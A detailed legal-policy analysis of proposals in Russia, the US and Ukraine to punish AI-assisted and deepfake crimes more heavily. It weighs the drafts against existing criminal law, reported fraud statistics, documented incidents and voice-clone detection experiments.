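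Of these crimes, only defamation was also in the 2024 bill. The lists seem to differ because the drafters had different dangers in mind. Nilov and Pushkov were concerned with imitation, so they chose crimes in which an offender can gain by passing for someone else. The ministry's list includes malicious software, which does not depend on imitation, presumably because AI lets people write programs they could not write themselves. News reports of the plan do not mention fraud, the crime that supporters of heavier penalties bring up most often, but the reports name criminal code articles only as examples.

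The ministry's approach has a weakness that the 2024 bill did not. A qualifying element is supposed to single out the worse cases of a crime. But programmers now routinely use AI to write code, and people who write malicious software presumably do too. If nearly every defendant under Article 273 had used AI, the new element would no longer single out the worse cases, and parliament would in effect have raised the penalty for the whole offence.

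Senator Artem Sheikin, first deputy chair of the upper house's committee on constitutional legislation, called the plan broadly justified in Парламентская газета, since AI can spread defamatory material faster and further and makes malicious software and cyberattacks easier to prepare. But he supported it only if precise wording limited the rule to cases where offenders used AI directly in the crime and this made the crime larger or more harmful. He also wanted the drafters to decide how investigators would confirm that someone had used AI and that it was linked to the crime, and he called for better digital forensics and more trained specialists.

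Sheikin's condition would narrow the rule considerably. Someone who generates a realistic video of a colleague taking a bribe would probably meet it, because the video makes the lie more harmful. The 2024 bill required only that the offender used an image or a voice, whether or not this made any difference. His version would be fairer, but prosecutors would also have to show what the crime would have looked like without AI.

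### Why a list can be more precise

The best argument for this approach is that parliament can decide crime by crime whether using a deepfake makes the offence worse. In fraud it often does, because the offender exploits the victim's trust. In many other crimes it may add little. A universal entry in Article 63 would leave that judgement to individual courts, whereas with a list parliament makes it in advance and sets a known range of penalties for each crime.

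Alikhadzhieva describes a group of Russian scholars who favour qualifying elements, which raise the penalty for an existing crime, over a ban on deepfakes themselves. They regard the technology as a tool with different uses, and see no danger to the public in a deepfake made and shared without an unlawful aim. Her examples of lawful use include a British charity's anti-malaria film in which software made David Beckham look old. In November 2023 a Moscow commercial court protected a deepfake, awarding 500,000 rubles to the owner of a comic video with a generated image of Keanu Reeves after another company used the video without permission.

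Neither a list of named crimes nor an entry in Article 63 would affect such lawful uses, but the entry would apply across the Criminal Code. The Code punishes "discrediting" the armed forces and spreading false information about them, so people prosecuted for political deepfakes, including satirical ones, would automatically be exposed to heavier treatment. With a list, deputies could raise the penalties for fraud without also raising those for speech. Someone who wants harsher sentences for phone fraudsters but distrusts the speech articles therefore has a good reason to prefer a list.

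Qualifying elements also suit crimes with several participants. A courier who collects cash from a victim is liable for the use of a cloned voice only if he knew about it, because an accomplice is liable only for what his own intent covered. Since the element is part of the charge, the prosecution must state it in the indictment, and the defence can contest it before sentencing.

### What the list misses

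Suppose a man makes a fake nude picture of a colleague and threatens to send it to her family. Under the 2024 bill, using the picture would raise his maximum sentence if he demanded money, which is extortion, but not if he demanded sex, which is a separate crime under Article 133 that the bill left out. Most people would think the demand for sex is at least as bad.

Alikhadzhieva's main criticism is that the 2024 bill left many such gaps. She lists about forty articles of the Code covering crimes that an offender could use a deepfake to commit, and the bill covered only six. The crimes it left out include driving a person to suicide, obstructing elections, manipulating markets, falsely reporting a terrorist attack, falsifying evidence and forging documents. She finds it hard to understand why the sponsors omitted crimes that are plainly more dangerous than the ones they chose.

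The most striking omission is pornography, which was apparently the most common use of deepfakes. Alikhadzhieva cites a count by the company Home Security Heroes in which pornography made up 98% of all deepfakes in 2023. That count covers online videos, not crimes that reached a court, and many of the videos would not fall under the Russian articles on pornography, but the omission is still odd for a bill about deepfakes.

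These gaps are less serious than they look. A blackmailer who uses a fake picture to demand sex is still guilty under Article 133, and the judge can treat the picture as a sign of how dangerous the crime was. But closing a gap requires a new law, and offenders can exploit the gap until that law passes. Bastrykin's argument that legislators will never list every possible act is strongest on this point.

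Alikhadzhieva draws the same conclusion and would put the rule in Article 63. Her proposed entry would cover any crime committed with personal data, special categories of personal data or biometric data, including data falsified with machine learning or AI. This would solve the problem of the missing crimes but create a much larger one, because even a name and a telephone number are personal data. Almost every phone fraud and many burglaries would qualify, even if the offender had not used AI.

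As a compromise, Parliament could add a qualifying element to the few articles where deepfakes clearly do the most harm, and a narrow entry in Article 63 for other crimes. The rule against counting a fact twice would stop a court from applying both to the same crime. Bastrykin's plan to begin with a universal rule and add narrower ones later would lead to something similar, although his universal rule is broad.

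### The American bill

U.S. legislators have tried the same technique. On 25 November 2025 Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, introduced a bill that would set special penalties for several federal crimes committed "with the assistance of artificial intelligence". U.S. Congress' *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025) would set a maximum of 20 years in prison for mail fraud, wire fraud (fraud by phone or internet) and money laundering, 30 years for bank fraud and 3 years for impersonating a federal official.

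The US bill would raise the maximum fines for these crimes but not the maximum prison terms, since federal law already allows the same terms when no AI is used. *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2025) nevertheless describes the bill as raising the ceiling on prison time. An American who used a cloned voice to defraud a mother over the phone would face up to 20 years with or without the bill, but his maximum fine would normally rise from $250,000 to $1 million.

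The bill is also unevenly drafted. Its mail and wire fraud sections would double the existing $1 million fine for frauds that affect a bank or exploit disaster relief, whether or not the offender used AI. Wire fraud that affects a bank already carries up to 30 years in prison, so the new 20-year maximum for wire fraud with AI would be lower than the existing one, and the text does not specify which would apply.

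The American trigger is much broader than that of the 2024 Russian bill. It sets no minimum for "assistance", so a scammer who used a chatbot to correct his spelling would qualify even if he never imitated anyone. The incidents the sponsors cite to justify the bill all involve imitation, including calls in the voices of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, so a bill limited to cloned voices and faces would have covered them. The section on federal officials protects satire and parody if the maker clearly discloses that the content is not authentic. The Russian bill, as Alikhadzhieva presents it, had no such clause, though satire would rarely amount to one of its six crimes.

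The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Fraud Deterrence Act*, still listed it there in July 2026. No later action has come to light. Unlike bills in the Duma, unfinished bills in the US Congress lapse when that Congress ends, so this one has until 3 January 2027 to pass.

Its central idea now appears in larger packages. Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced one in April 2026, described in *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026) as a collection of more than 20 proposals. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says it would increase penalties for AI fraud and impersonation. In June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of another package. It would double the fines for mail, wire and bank fraud and money laundering when AI is used,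 according to *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

### The Ukrainian draft

Three deputies from Ukraine's ruling party registered draft law No. 15379 on 3 July 2026. It would amend only Article 190 of the Ukrainian Criminal Code, which covers fraud. According to dev.ua's *Ukraine wants to criminalize fraud using AI and deepfakes. What MPs propose*, part 4 would refer to illegal operations using "information and communication systems or artificial intelligence systems". A note would define AI systems as technology that turns input data into content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions with signs of human intellectual activity, and would single out deepfakes that mislead the victim.

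In August 2026, the Research Service of the Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament, published *Informational Reference on the Draft Law of Ukraine*, its analysis of a bill on AI fraud. The sponsors had promised to criminalise fraud with AI and increase liability for it, but the Research Service found that the draft did neither and only reworded an existing qualifying element. Fraud is a crime in Ukraine however the offender deceives the victim, and the researchers treated deepfakes as one more method, alongside phone calls, email and chatbots. CPLR, a Ukrainian legal think tank, made a similar point about a different draft, noting that parts 4 and 5 of Article 190 already cover fraud through the unlawful use of information technology and fraud by organised groups, with 6 to 12 years in prison.

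The researchers are right that the draft contains no new penalty, but rewording can still change who receives the existing one. If a Ukrainian court would not treat a phone call in a cloned voice as an unlawful computer operation, the caller currently falls under a milder part of the article. Adding AI systems to part 4 could move the caller into that part, which carries the heavier penalty. The sponsors' claim to have increased liability would then be true only for cases that the current wording misses.

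The Research Service also objected to the definition. It argued that technical terms become outdated quickly and that Ukraine will need a general law on AI anyway as it adapts its legislation to EU law. A separate definition for one article on fraud could soon conflict with that general law. The Service suggested either referring to the future law once parliament has passed it or using a neutral phrase such as "with the use of artificial intelligence technologies", with no definition in the Criminal Code.

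This position is compatible with Sheikin's demand for exact wording, because the Ukrainian researchers were concerned with what counts as AI, and Sheikin with what AI must have contributed to the crime. A legislature could leave the technology undefined and still require that its use made the crime larger or more harmful. Neither the Ukrainian draft nor the American bill does this.

No vote on the Ukrainian draft had come to light by 5 December 2026.

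## The case against special penalties for AI

The most important opponent of the bills is the Russian Government, although its reported objections mostly concern timing and form. Some lawyers and technology experts go further and argue that the Criminal Code already punishes harmful uses of deepfakes, so a separate rule for the technology is unnecessary.

### The Government's reviews

Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko signalled the Government's opposition in his review of the LDPR bill of July 2026. According to Парламентская газета, he wrote that the remarks in the official reviews of 22 July 2024 and 22 August 2025, which dealt with similar proposals, also applied to the LDPR bill and that the Government's position had not changed. The newspaper did not repeat the remarks or name the earlier bills. Neither earlier review has been found, though the Duma's online record may contain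 both.

The July 2024 review probably concerned the bill by Yaroslav Nilov and Alexei Pushkov on the use of a face or voice in six named crimes. This is an inference from the timing, since www1.ru described the bill as a draft in June 2024 and the sponsors submitted it in September, so the Government would be expected to review it around July. The Government is known to have asked the sponsors to rework the text, but nothing else is known of its response to that bill.

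www1.ru's *«ИИ — ещё не отягчающее»* (May 2025) reported on a draft Government review of a deputies' bill that would have added the use of AI to the aggravating circumstances in Article 63, crediting the story to Baza, a Russian news outlet. Government departments were still approving the draft at the time, so the review of August 2025 may be the final version. But the two are more than three months apart, and the August text may differ from the draft or even concern another bill.

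The draft called the measure premature. It also argued that AI and other information and communication technologies need a systematic approach, and that isolated changes could cause legal uncertainty.

It was reasonable to call the change premature in May 2025, because President Putin had ordered a study of the same question only a month earlier. That objection weakens with time, and Grigorenko was still relying on the old reviews in July 2026. The objection to isolated changes is odd when applied to Article 63, since an entry there applies to every crime in the Code. It fits the 2024 bill better, which covered six crimes in three different wordings. The worry about uncertainty is more serious, because Russia had no general law on AI in 2025 and a court applying the new entry would have had no obvious source for a definition.

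All of these objections are compatible with the view that using AI makes a crime worse. The Government called the bill premature, and would presumably have called it unnecessary if it thought AI made a crime no worse. The Interior Ministry, part of the same Government, was preparing its own heavier penalties two months after Grigorenko's review became public. Opponents of the bills can count on the Government to delay them, but perhaps not for long.

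The Supreme Court should have reviewed the same bills, but no such review has come to light. One would have been useful, since judges would have to apply the new rules. No official review of the August 2026 bill has come to light either, and Ведомости mentioned none when it reported the bill. If that bill also adds an entry to Article 63, the Government could repeat what it told the LDPR.

### The liability provisions dropped from the AI law

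The framework law on AI, which the Duma passed on 8 July 2026, might have provided the systematic approach that the Government wanted. The first version was more ambitious than the one that passed. The Digital Ministry published it on 18 March and took comments until 15 April, according to *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026), a briefing by the law firm KKMP. It set out separate duties for the developer of a model, the operator of a system, the owner of a service and the user. KKMP explained that even a company that put its own interface on somebody else's model would count as an operator.

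Meduza's *Russian businesses warn AI regulation bill would raise costs and restrict access* (2026) reported that large companies and business associations had warned that the draft AI regulation bill would create serious risks for business and the public. More than 150 experts took part in the consultation, including representatives of the oil company Rosneft and the mobile operator MegaFon. By 22 June the Government had prepared a revised version that dropped the regulation of most neural networks, according to Life.ru's *Правительство РФ отказалось от регулирования большинства нейросетей* (2026).

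The revision also removed the provisions on liability for the use of AI. Denuo attributes this to criticism from a presidential council on civil legislation, whose experts found that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright. The same revision dropped a ban on cross-border AI solutions, the concept of "trusted models" and the rules on copyright in AI-made works.

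The reported reasons for the omission concern civil law and copyright, and an AI law could not have set criminal penalties anyway, so the omission should not be read as a decision against punishing AI crime more heavily. Someone who clones a voice to steal money is still criminally liable for fraud, whether or not another law allocates liability between developers and operators.

The law that passed does little on crime to meet the Government's demand for a systematic approach. It has just 13 articles (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*). Its definition of AI could help the drafters of a criminal bill, but its main duties apply only to large general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. A program that only clones voices would fall outside those duties because it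 isn't general-purpose.

The Communist Party's Moscow newspaper reported that Grigorenko described the AI law as not prohibitive and said the Government was trying to balance preventing risks against the industry's growth (КПРФ, 2026). That aim gives the Government little reason to resist the criminal bills, since longer sentences for fraudsters place no burden on developers. Grigorenko may have signed his review of the LDPR bill before the Duma voted on the AI law, because the sponsors needed the review by 14 July. We therefore can't tell from the review whether he thinks the new law resolves any of the earlier objections.

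### What the Criminal Code already punishes

Leonid Golovko, a Russian legal scholar, considers special penalties redundant. Alikhadzhieva quotes him as saying that criminal law already has every tool it needs against fraud, which remains fraud whether the offender lies in person, by telephone or with a fake video. He adds that AI is beside the point, because people make the fakes and do so for gain. He is right about who makes the fakes and why, but none of the Russian bills treats software as the offender.

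His main point is hard to dispute. The Supreme Court told lower courts in 2017 that the lie in a fraud can concern any circumstance, including who the offender is. A scammer who clones a daughter's voice is lying about their identity. The court's 2015 guidance on extortion also supports opponents of the bills. Under that guidance, the damaging information a blackmailer threatens to spread need not be true, so a fake nude picture serves as well as a real one. Defamation requires a falsehood, and a deepfake qualifies as one.

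Other articles cover the theft of the raw material, the fabrication of evidence and publication online. *Дипфейк-технологии и биометрические данные* (Alikhadzhieva and Mosechkin, 2025) lists most of the articles in this table.

| What the offender does | Article | What the prosecution must show |
|---|---|---|
| Poses as a relative to obtain money | 159, fraud | The deception led someone to part with property |
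| Demands money for not publishing a fake nude | 163, extortion | A threat to spread shameful or seriously harmful information |
| Posts a fake of a colleague taking a bribe | 128.1, defamation | The offender knew it was false, and it harms the person's honour or reputation |
| Sends police a fake video of a crime | 306, false accusation | The offender knew it was false |
| Breaks into an account to copy someone's recordings | 272, unlawful access | Access to protected data that led to copying or damage |
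| Uses stolen recordings to build a voice clone | 272.1, personal data | Personal data in digital form, obtained illegally |
| Distributes fake pornography | 242, or 242.1 if it shows a child | The material is pornographic |
| Publishes a fake report of a disaster | 207.1, false information | A known falsehood about a danger to life, presented as reliable |
| Publishes a fake about the armed forces | 207.3, false information | A known falsehood, presented as reliable |

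The article on personal data, Article 272.1, is the most underrated of these. The man who obtains 4,000 rubles with a cloned voice faces at most two years for fraud. If he made the clone from recordings he knew were stolen, prosecutors could add a charge under Article 272.1, which carries up to four years in its basic form and more if he acted for gain. In that case, existing law already does much of what the bill's supporters want. It probably does not if he took the voice from a public video, because Article 272.1 applies only to data obtained illegally.

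The Code also punishes some kinds of fabrication more heavily without mentioning any technology. A false accusation that involves artificially created evidence carries up to six years under Article 306, and Mosechkin notes a similar qualifying element in the article on false information about the armed forces. Both provisions can apply whether the fake is a deepfake or a photograph doctored by hand. Legislators can therefore raise the penalty for faking without writing AI into the Code, though doing so accepts that faking can make a crime worse.

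### The reply that deepfakes are more convincing

Supporters of the bills can accept almost all of this. They object that the law treats fraud with a cloned voice like any other fraud, when the tool gives the offender a much better chance of success. Alikhadzhieva quotes the explanatory note to the 2024 bill, in which Nilov and Pushkov argued that a non-specialist can hardly tell modern fakes from reality. She also quotes the scholars Bodrov and Lebedeva, who add that exposing a fake takes special software or experts. Ilyukhin reported that Anton Tkachev, the deputy who defended the Investigative Committee's draft, would single out technologies that help offenders hide their traces or get around protective systems.

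Valery Sidorenko, a member of the Digital Ministry's public council, told the television channel Звезда that recognising AI as an aggravating circumstance would be excessive. Юсупов (2026), in *В ОС Минцифры выступили против ужесточения наказания за преступления с применением ИИ*, quotes him as saying that the problem is people, not their tools, and that nobody treats the use of a phone, the internet or Photoshop as aggravating. Sidorenko would rather see more prevention, more public information about scams and continued work against organised gangs, for which he thinks the police already have the means.

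Sidorenko's comparison, meant to show that the idea leads to absurd results, is weaker than it sounds. Article 63 has no general entry for the internet, but several articles on particular crimes do raise the penalty for using it, including those on selling drugs, driving a person to suicide and defamation. Supporters of the idea had also already made proposals, in July 2026, that would cover his other examples. The LDPR bill would cover Photoshop, and the Committee's draft would cover phones.

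A better answer to the argument about realism is that a more convincing cloned voice will tend to bring in more money, and the maximum sentence for fraud already rises with the loss. Mosechkin describes a company in Hong Kong that lost $25.6 million after an employee joined a video conference with fakes of its director and senior managers. A similar loss in Russia would far exceed the one-million-ruble threshold for the ten-year maximum. An additional penalty for the deepfake would partly punish the same harm twice.

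The answer also works for many failed frauds. If prosecutors can prove that the offender intended to take more than a million rubles, he faces up to seven and a half years, three-quarters of the ten-year maximum, even if he got nothing. It works less well for harm that money does not measure. The 4,000 rubles do not reflect, for example, the distress of a mother who believes for an hour that her daughter is in danger.

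Supporters are right that two frauds with the same loss can differ in seriousness, but a judge can already reflect that within the existing sentencing range. A special rule is needed only where the range is too low, which for fraud means the small cases with a two-year maximum. Someone who thinks two years is enough for those cases has no reason to change the range, however lifelike deepfakes become.

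### Why a rule about AI could age badly

Mosechkin agrees that AI sometimes makes a crime more dangerous, but he thinks it illogical to single out one method of faking a person. People forged photographs and documents long before AI, and a good silicone mask can hide an offender's identity almost as well as a deepfake. A rule limited to AI would not cover masks or new techniques that don't use AI.

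He also cites the law on theft as a warning. In 2018 legislators made stealing from a bank account a qualifying element, with a maximum sentence of six years, on the grounds that such thefts required technical knowledge and were especially dangerous. They later became the typical form of theft, but he notes that legislators had not revised the provision. It could apply to a person who found a bank card and used it to buy groceries, which takes no technical knowledge.

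The same could happen to a rule about cloned voices once most phone fraudsters use them, and to the Interior Ministry's plan covering malicious software. Supporters could reasonably reply that using a cloned voice is just as cruel when the practice is common.

### Harms that heavier penalties would not reach

Mosechkin does not think existing law is enough, and his examples are the best evidence against Golovko's position. In 2023 people synthesised the voices of Russian voice actors without consent and sold the recordings. Someone used a well-known actress's voice in advertisements for erotic and pornographic material. Prosecutors would struggle to fit some of these cases into any article. Defamation comes closest, but it requires a false statement that damages a person's honour or reputation, and using a voice in an ordinary advertisement may not involve one. He also points out that some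 crimes do not cover the suffering of the person whose likeness the offender used. For instance, in the cloned-voice fraud the mother is the victim of the theft, but the daughter has lost nothing that Article 159 protects.

These are real gaps, but neither an aggravating circumstance nor a qualifying element would close them, because there may be no other crime to attach either one to.

Mosechkin instead proposes a separate offence, modelled partly on Article 327, which punishes forging documents. It would cover faked faces, voices, fingerprints and genetic information, whatever technology the forger used. He argues such forgery is more dangerous when it is meant to hide another crime or make one easier. That would help with an accomplice who builds the clone, but less with the actress, unless the advertisement itself broke the law. Sitnik, a scholar whom Alikhadzhieva cites, objected to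 making the mere use of the technology an offence, because courts might have to convict a person twice for one act, such as making fake pornography.

Sidorenko said it might one day be necessary to restrict the spread of models whose built-in limits hackers have removed for criminal use, but only after a careful assessment of the consequences. Such a rule would apply to the people who supply these tools, who would not be affected by longer sentences for the people who use them to commit crimes.

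## How common and how harmful deepfake crime is in Russia

Supporters of heavier penalties assume that deepfake crime is growing and that it does more damage than ordinary deception. It is very likely growing, although nobody seems to have measured the growth well. The damage is harder to judge because the Interior Ministry and Russia's largest bank have given loss figures for the same five months that differ tenfold, and neither has compared frauds that used a deepfake with similar frauds that did not.

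### The count of 900 deepfakes

The most widely repeated figure is about 900 unique deepfakes found by September 2026, which the newspaper Известия reported on 16 October. It came from Dmitry Markov, chief executive of VisionLabs, a Russian company that makes face recognition software. Вести quotes his full series: 84 in 2024, 627 in 2025 and about 900 by September 2026. The business news agency Прайм used the 10.7-fold rise from the first number to the last in its headline.

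It is unclear whether 900 is the number found in 2026 or a running total. If each number covers a separate year, VisionLabs found about 52 new fakes a month in 2025 and about 112 a month in 2026, so the pace more than doubled. If the numbers are running totals, it found about 45 a month in 2025 and 34 a month in 2026, so the pace fell by a quarter. Markov's wording fits either reading. The period of "two and a half years" doesn't settle the question, because 84 is the figure for all of 2024, not the count at the start of that year.

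Life.ru's *Число дипфейков в РФ выросло более чем в 10 раз* (2026) describes these as unique deepfakes used to deceive Russians, which presumably means that each distinct fake is counted once, however many copies circulate. Markov said offenders use each one many times, resulting in tens of thousands of attacks a year.

VisionLabs's count of 900 deepfakes doesn't measure the number of crimes. If fraudsters send one fake video of an official to ten thousand people and fifty of them pay, VisionLabs would count one deepfake, while the police might open fifty cases. A fake that only spreads a political lie might lead to no case. The count probably misses some crimes too. If a man clones a woman's voice for a single call to her mother, a company could count the fake only if somebody recorded the call and passed it on. Supporters of the bills describe this kind of fraud more often than any other.

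VisionLabs also benefits when banks worry about deepfakes, because it has detection technology to sell. In June 2026 the technology site Ferra.ru reported that the company had built a detector that sorts fakes into four types, such as swapped faces and altered lip movements, and identifies the program that made them. The article presented it as especially useful to the financial sector. VisionLabs' commercial interest doesn't make Markov's numbers wrong, but a company that searches harder each year, with better tools, will find more fakes even if the real number stays the same. The detector works on photographs and video, so if the count depends on it, voice-only fakes are missing.

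Prices are better evidence of growth than the count. The radio station Говорит Москва, summarising an article in Ведомости, reported that a deepfake costs criminals only about 50 rubles to make. At that price, even a fraud that brings in 4,000 rubles is worthwhile. Experts told Известия that a voice clone may need no more than three to 30 seconds of recorded speech. In November CNews, a technology news site, reported that making deepfakes had become 100 times cheaper and that incidents were growing exponentially. That report apparently relied on Smart Engines, another company with products to sell, and a fall in price doesn't measure the number of crimes. But criminals are unlikely to ignore a tool that has become so cheap.

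Surveys measure exposure to deepfakes rather than crime. In July Ведомости reported that more than half of Russians see deepfakes on social media and that one user in three sees them at least once a week. Most of these are probably jokes and advertising. People can also report only the fakes they noticed, or thought they noticed, so someone fooled by a perfect fake would say they had seen none.

### Two loss figures for the same five months

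Fraudsters used deepfakes to deceive 4,000 people in the first five months of 2026, according to Interior Ministry figures reported by the television channel Звезда. Danil Filippov, deputy head of the ministry's investigative department, gave the figures at the St Petersburg legal forum on 24 June. He put the damage at 21 billion rubles and the average sum at up to 16 million.

A week later Stanislav Kuznetsov, deputy chairman of the board of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, also gave a figure of at least 4,000 victims for those months, but he put the total loss at just over 2 billion rubles.

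| Speaker | Victims, January to May 2026 | Total loss | Total divided by victims | Average loss reported alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filippov, Interior Ministry | 4,000 | 21 billion rubles | 5.25 million | Up to 16 million |
| Kuznetsov, Sberbank | At least 4,000 | Over 2 billion rubles | About 500,000 | Up to 16 million |

The figures in each row are inconsistent. If 4,000 people had lost 16 million rubles each, the total would be 64 billion. At that average, Filippov's total would cover about 1,300 victims and Kuznetsov's about 125. The 16 million may describe a smaller group, such as the largest thefts or the cases that Sberbank examined itself. Kuznetsov told Вести at the start of June that the average amount stolen in deepfake crimes was 15 to 16 million rubles, so the average may come from the bank and the number of victims from the police.

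A misplaced decimal point might explain the difference between the totals, though this is a guess. A loss of 2.1 billion rubles would match Kuznetsov's "over 2 billion" and would become Filippov's 21 billion if someone dropped the point. РИА Новости also reported 21 billion, but from the same speech, so both outlets would have repeated any slip by the speaker. No correction from the ministry has come to light.

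The two men may have taken the figure of 4,000 from the same source, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. It is also unclear how anyone established that deepfakes were used. If the police relied on what victims told them, some of the 4,000 may have heard a skilled mimic, or panicked and mistook a stranger on a bad line for someone they knew.

In an early September interview with РИА Новости, Kuznetsov again said that losses in 2026 had passed 2 billion rubles. He was probably repeating an old figure, since a current one would mean that losses had grown little over the summer.

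The same goes for Kuznetsov's statement that deepfakes had multiplied 26 times in a year and a half. He had given that number on 1 July, in Ведомости's *Количество дипфейков в России выросло в 26 раз с начала 2025 года* (2026). The reports differ on what grew 26-fold. Ведомости refers to the number of deepfakes, Говорит Москва to the amount of such material on the internet, and the opening of the September report to cases of fraud, though the September report quotes Kuznetsov as speaking about the number of deepfakes. A 26-fold rise in fraud cases would be a strong argument for the bills, but he does not seem to have claimed one.

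Sberbank also has an interest here. Вести reported in June that it had developed its own technology, Aletheia, for recognising deepfakes on mobile phones. A bank may also look less careless if its customers fell for something hardly anyone could have detected. But Sberbank can see its customers' actual transfers, which VisionLabs cannot, and its loss figure is the lower of the two. Of the two totals, "a little over 2 billion rubles" seems safer to use, though with little confidence.

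### Deepfakes as a share of all fraud

Filippov called deepfakes the most dangerous tool fraudsters have, but Российская газета reports that he also said the technology was not yet very widespread. He expected fraudsters to use it everywhere if it developed further. Kuznetsov said deepfakes still made up a small share of all cyber fraud. The headlines mostly left out both officials' qualifications.

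Deepfake crime appears to be a small share of the crime committed with information technology in Russia. The police registered about 765,000 IT crimes in 2024, roughly two-fifths of all registered crime, according to Interior Ministry statistics. Four thousand deepfake victims in five months of 2026 would come to 9,600 in a year, or a little over one for every hundred of those IT crimes. The comparison is rough because it sets victims against crimes and 2026 against 2024, but the true share would have to be many times larger to be more than a small part of the total.

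Deepfakes' share of the money stolen is less certain. The Bank of Russia counted 27.5 billion rubles stolen from bank customers in 2024, so Filippov's total of 21 billion for five months of deepfakes would equal three-quarters of a full year's thefts of every kind. That casts some doubt on his figure but doesn't refute it, because the central bank counts only what banks report to it as transfers made without the customer's consent, and police totals are much higher. Вести reported in a May 2026 headline that cybercriminals had used cryptocurrency to move 300 billion stolen rubles out of the country's reach in 2025. If that money moved evenly through the year, five months would account for 125 billion rubles. Deepfake thefts of 2 billion rubles would equal less than 2% of that amount, and 21 billion would equal about 17%.

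The Interior Ministry, the Bank of Russia and the Prosecutor General's Office do not appear to have published separate figures for crimes involving AI in 2025 or 2026. One reason may be that the Criminal Code doesn't mention AI. An officer who registers a fraud has to record the article and the loss, but the definition of the crime doesn't depend on whether the voice was synthetic. In November the Interior Ministry called crimes that use AI one of the most pressing areas of its work, according to Вести, and stressed the danger to systems that identify people by their face or voice. It offered advice on checking a caller's identity through another channel, but the report gave no number of cases. Any of the bills would at least require courts to note when AI played a part, which would improve the statistics.

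The overall trend in cybercrime doesn't match the alarm about deepfakes either. Kuznetsov told Вести in June that cybercrime was still falling in 2026, but that the schemes had become longer and more convincing and the average amount stolen had grown considerably. This fits a shift from many crude calls to fewer, better prepared ones, so deepfakes could be increasing quickly even as the number of victims falls. A legislator who cares about the number of victims would see this as less urgent than one who cares about the worst cases.

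### Whether deepfakes cause the larger losses

An average theft of 16 million rubles, or even 500,000, is far more than most phone fraudsters obtain, but this doesn't show that deepfakes make fraud more damaging. Kuznetsov told РИА Новости that offenders generally use them in targeted attacks, when they see a chance to steal a large sum. Such attacks could cause large losses even without deepfakes.

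Separating the two effects would require comparing similar victims, approached with similar stories, with and without a deepfake. Police and bank records might allow a rough version of this, but no such comparison from Russia has come to light. The old scam in which a sobbing caller claims to be a relative in trouble worked for years without voice cloning, because frightened parents imagined the resemblance themselves. A cloned voice probably persuades more people, but how many more is unknown, and the case for a heavier penalty depends on that number.

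On either total, the average deepfake fraud is well above 250,000 rubles, and the 2024 bill on named crimes would not have raised the maximum sentence for thefts that large. The average can be high even if many thefts are small, so some offenders would certainly have faced a higher maximum. But if Kuznetsov is right about targeted attacks, the bill would not have changed the maximum for the typical deepfake fraudster.

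### What the bills' sponsors could have relied on

Российская газета and Коммерсантъ reported two reasons for the LDPR bill of July 2026, the realism of deepfakes and the difficulty of proof, and neither is a statistic. No figure from the party's campaign for the bill could be traced to an original count. The deputies could easily have quoted Filippov's or Kuznetsov's numbers, which were both in the news in the three weeks before they submitted the bill, but nothing found shows that they did. The VisionLabs count came out three months too late to have influenced this bill or the one reported in August.

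Звезда reports that Filippov, who gave the highest loss figure, proposed in his speech to define deepfakes in civil law, require labels on both synthetic and real content, and protect a person's digital identity on a par with the physical person. He does not appear to have used the loss figure to argue for longer sentences.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns fraud. It gives some support to a rule for Article 159 but very little to one that covers the whole Criminal Code, since nobody has published even an unreliable count of deepfakes in murders, elections or market manipulation. The Government may have drawn the same distinction. According to Прайм, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said in March 2026 that the Government was proposing to treat the use of AI for fraud as an aggravating circumstance. That is hard to reconcile with his review of the LDPR bill a few months later, in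 which he stood by the Government's earlier objections. He may have objected because the LDPR bill applied to every crime and he wanted a rule only for fraud, or the Government may have preferred its own text.

### Documented cases

No known Russian fraud case has a documented deepfake, a documented loss and a conviction. This is surprising if deepfakes deceived 4,000 people in five months, although cases from 2026 may not have reached judgment yet. The detailed example that Russian scholars cite, a $25.6 million fraud carried out over a video conference, happened in Hong Kong.

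In the best-known Russian incident, in June 2023, intruders broke into radio and television broadcasts in regions near the Ukrainian border and played a fake address in Vladimir Putin's voice. It announced that Ukrainian troops had invaded, declared martial law in three regions and ordered a general mobilisation. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov confirmed the hack. The harm was fear and confusion rather than theft, so figures for financial losses don't include it. No conviction over the broadcast has been found.

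Известия linked its October 2026 report to a more recent group of fakes, which imitated the heads of Russian regions. One was a false video of the governor of Kuzbass, a coal-mining region in Siberia. Here too, no sum of money or sentence is known. Experts told the newspaper that offenders also target ordinary people, turning their photographs into intimate images for blackmail. These victims have good reason not to go to the police, so official counts may miss this crime more often than fraud.

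These incidents suggest that the debate focuses too much on money. A fake announcement of mobilisation could do more harm than many thefts. But in these incidents the fake was all or nearly all of the offence, and other articles, such as those on spreading false information, may already apply.

### Whether people can tell a clone from a real voice

Experiments give firmer evidence of how well deepfakes deceive people than any Russian statistic does. In the most relevant one, reported in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid played listeners pairs of recordings and asked whether the same person was speaking. When one recording was real and the other was an AI clone of that speaker, listeners judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. In a separate task, they recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of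 the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Lavan and colleagues (2025) came to a similar result in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. They used 80 voices, half of them human and half made with AI. Listeners took 58% of the clones for human, almost the same as the 62% for real human voices. The figure was 41% for artificial voices that did not copy a particular person. This is relevant to the bills because, in that experiment, imitating a real person made an artificial voice more convincing. An invented bank security officer's voice may be somewhat easier to detect than a clone of a daughter's voice, although software has improved since.

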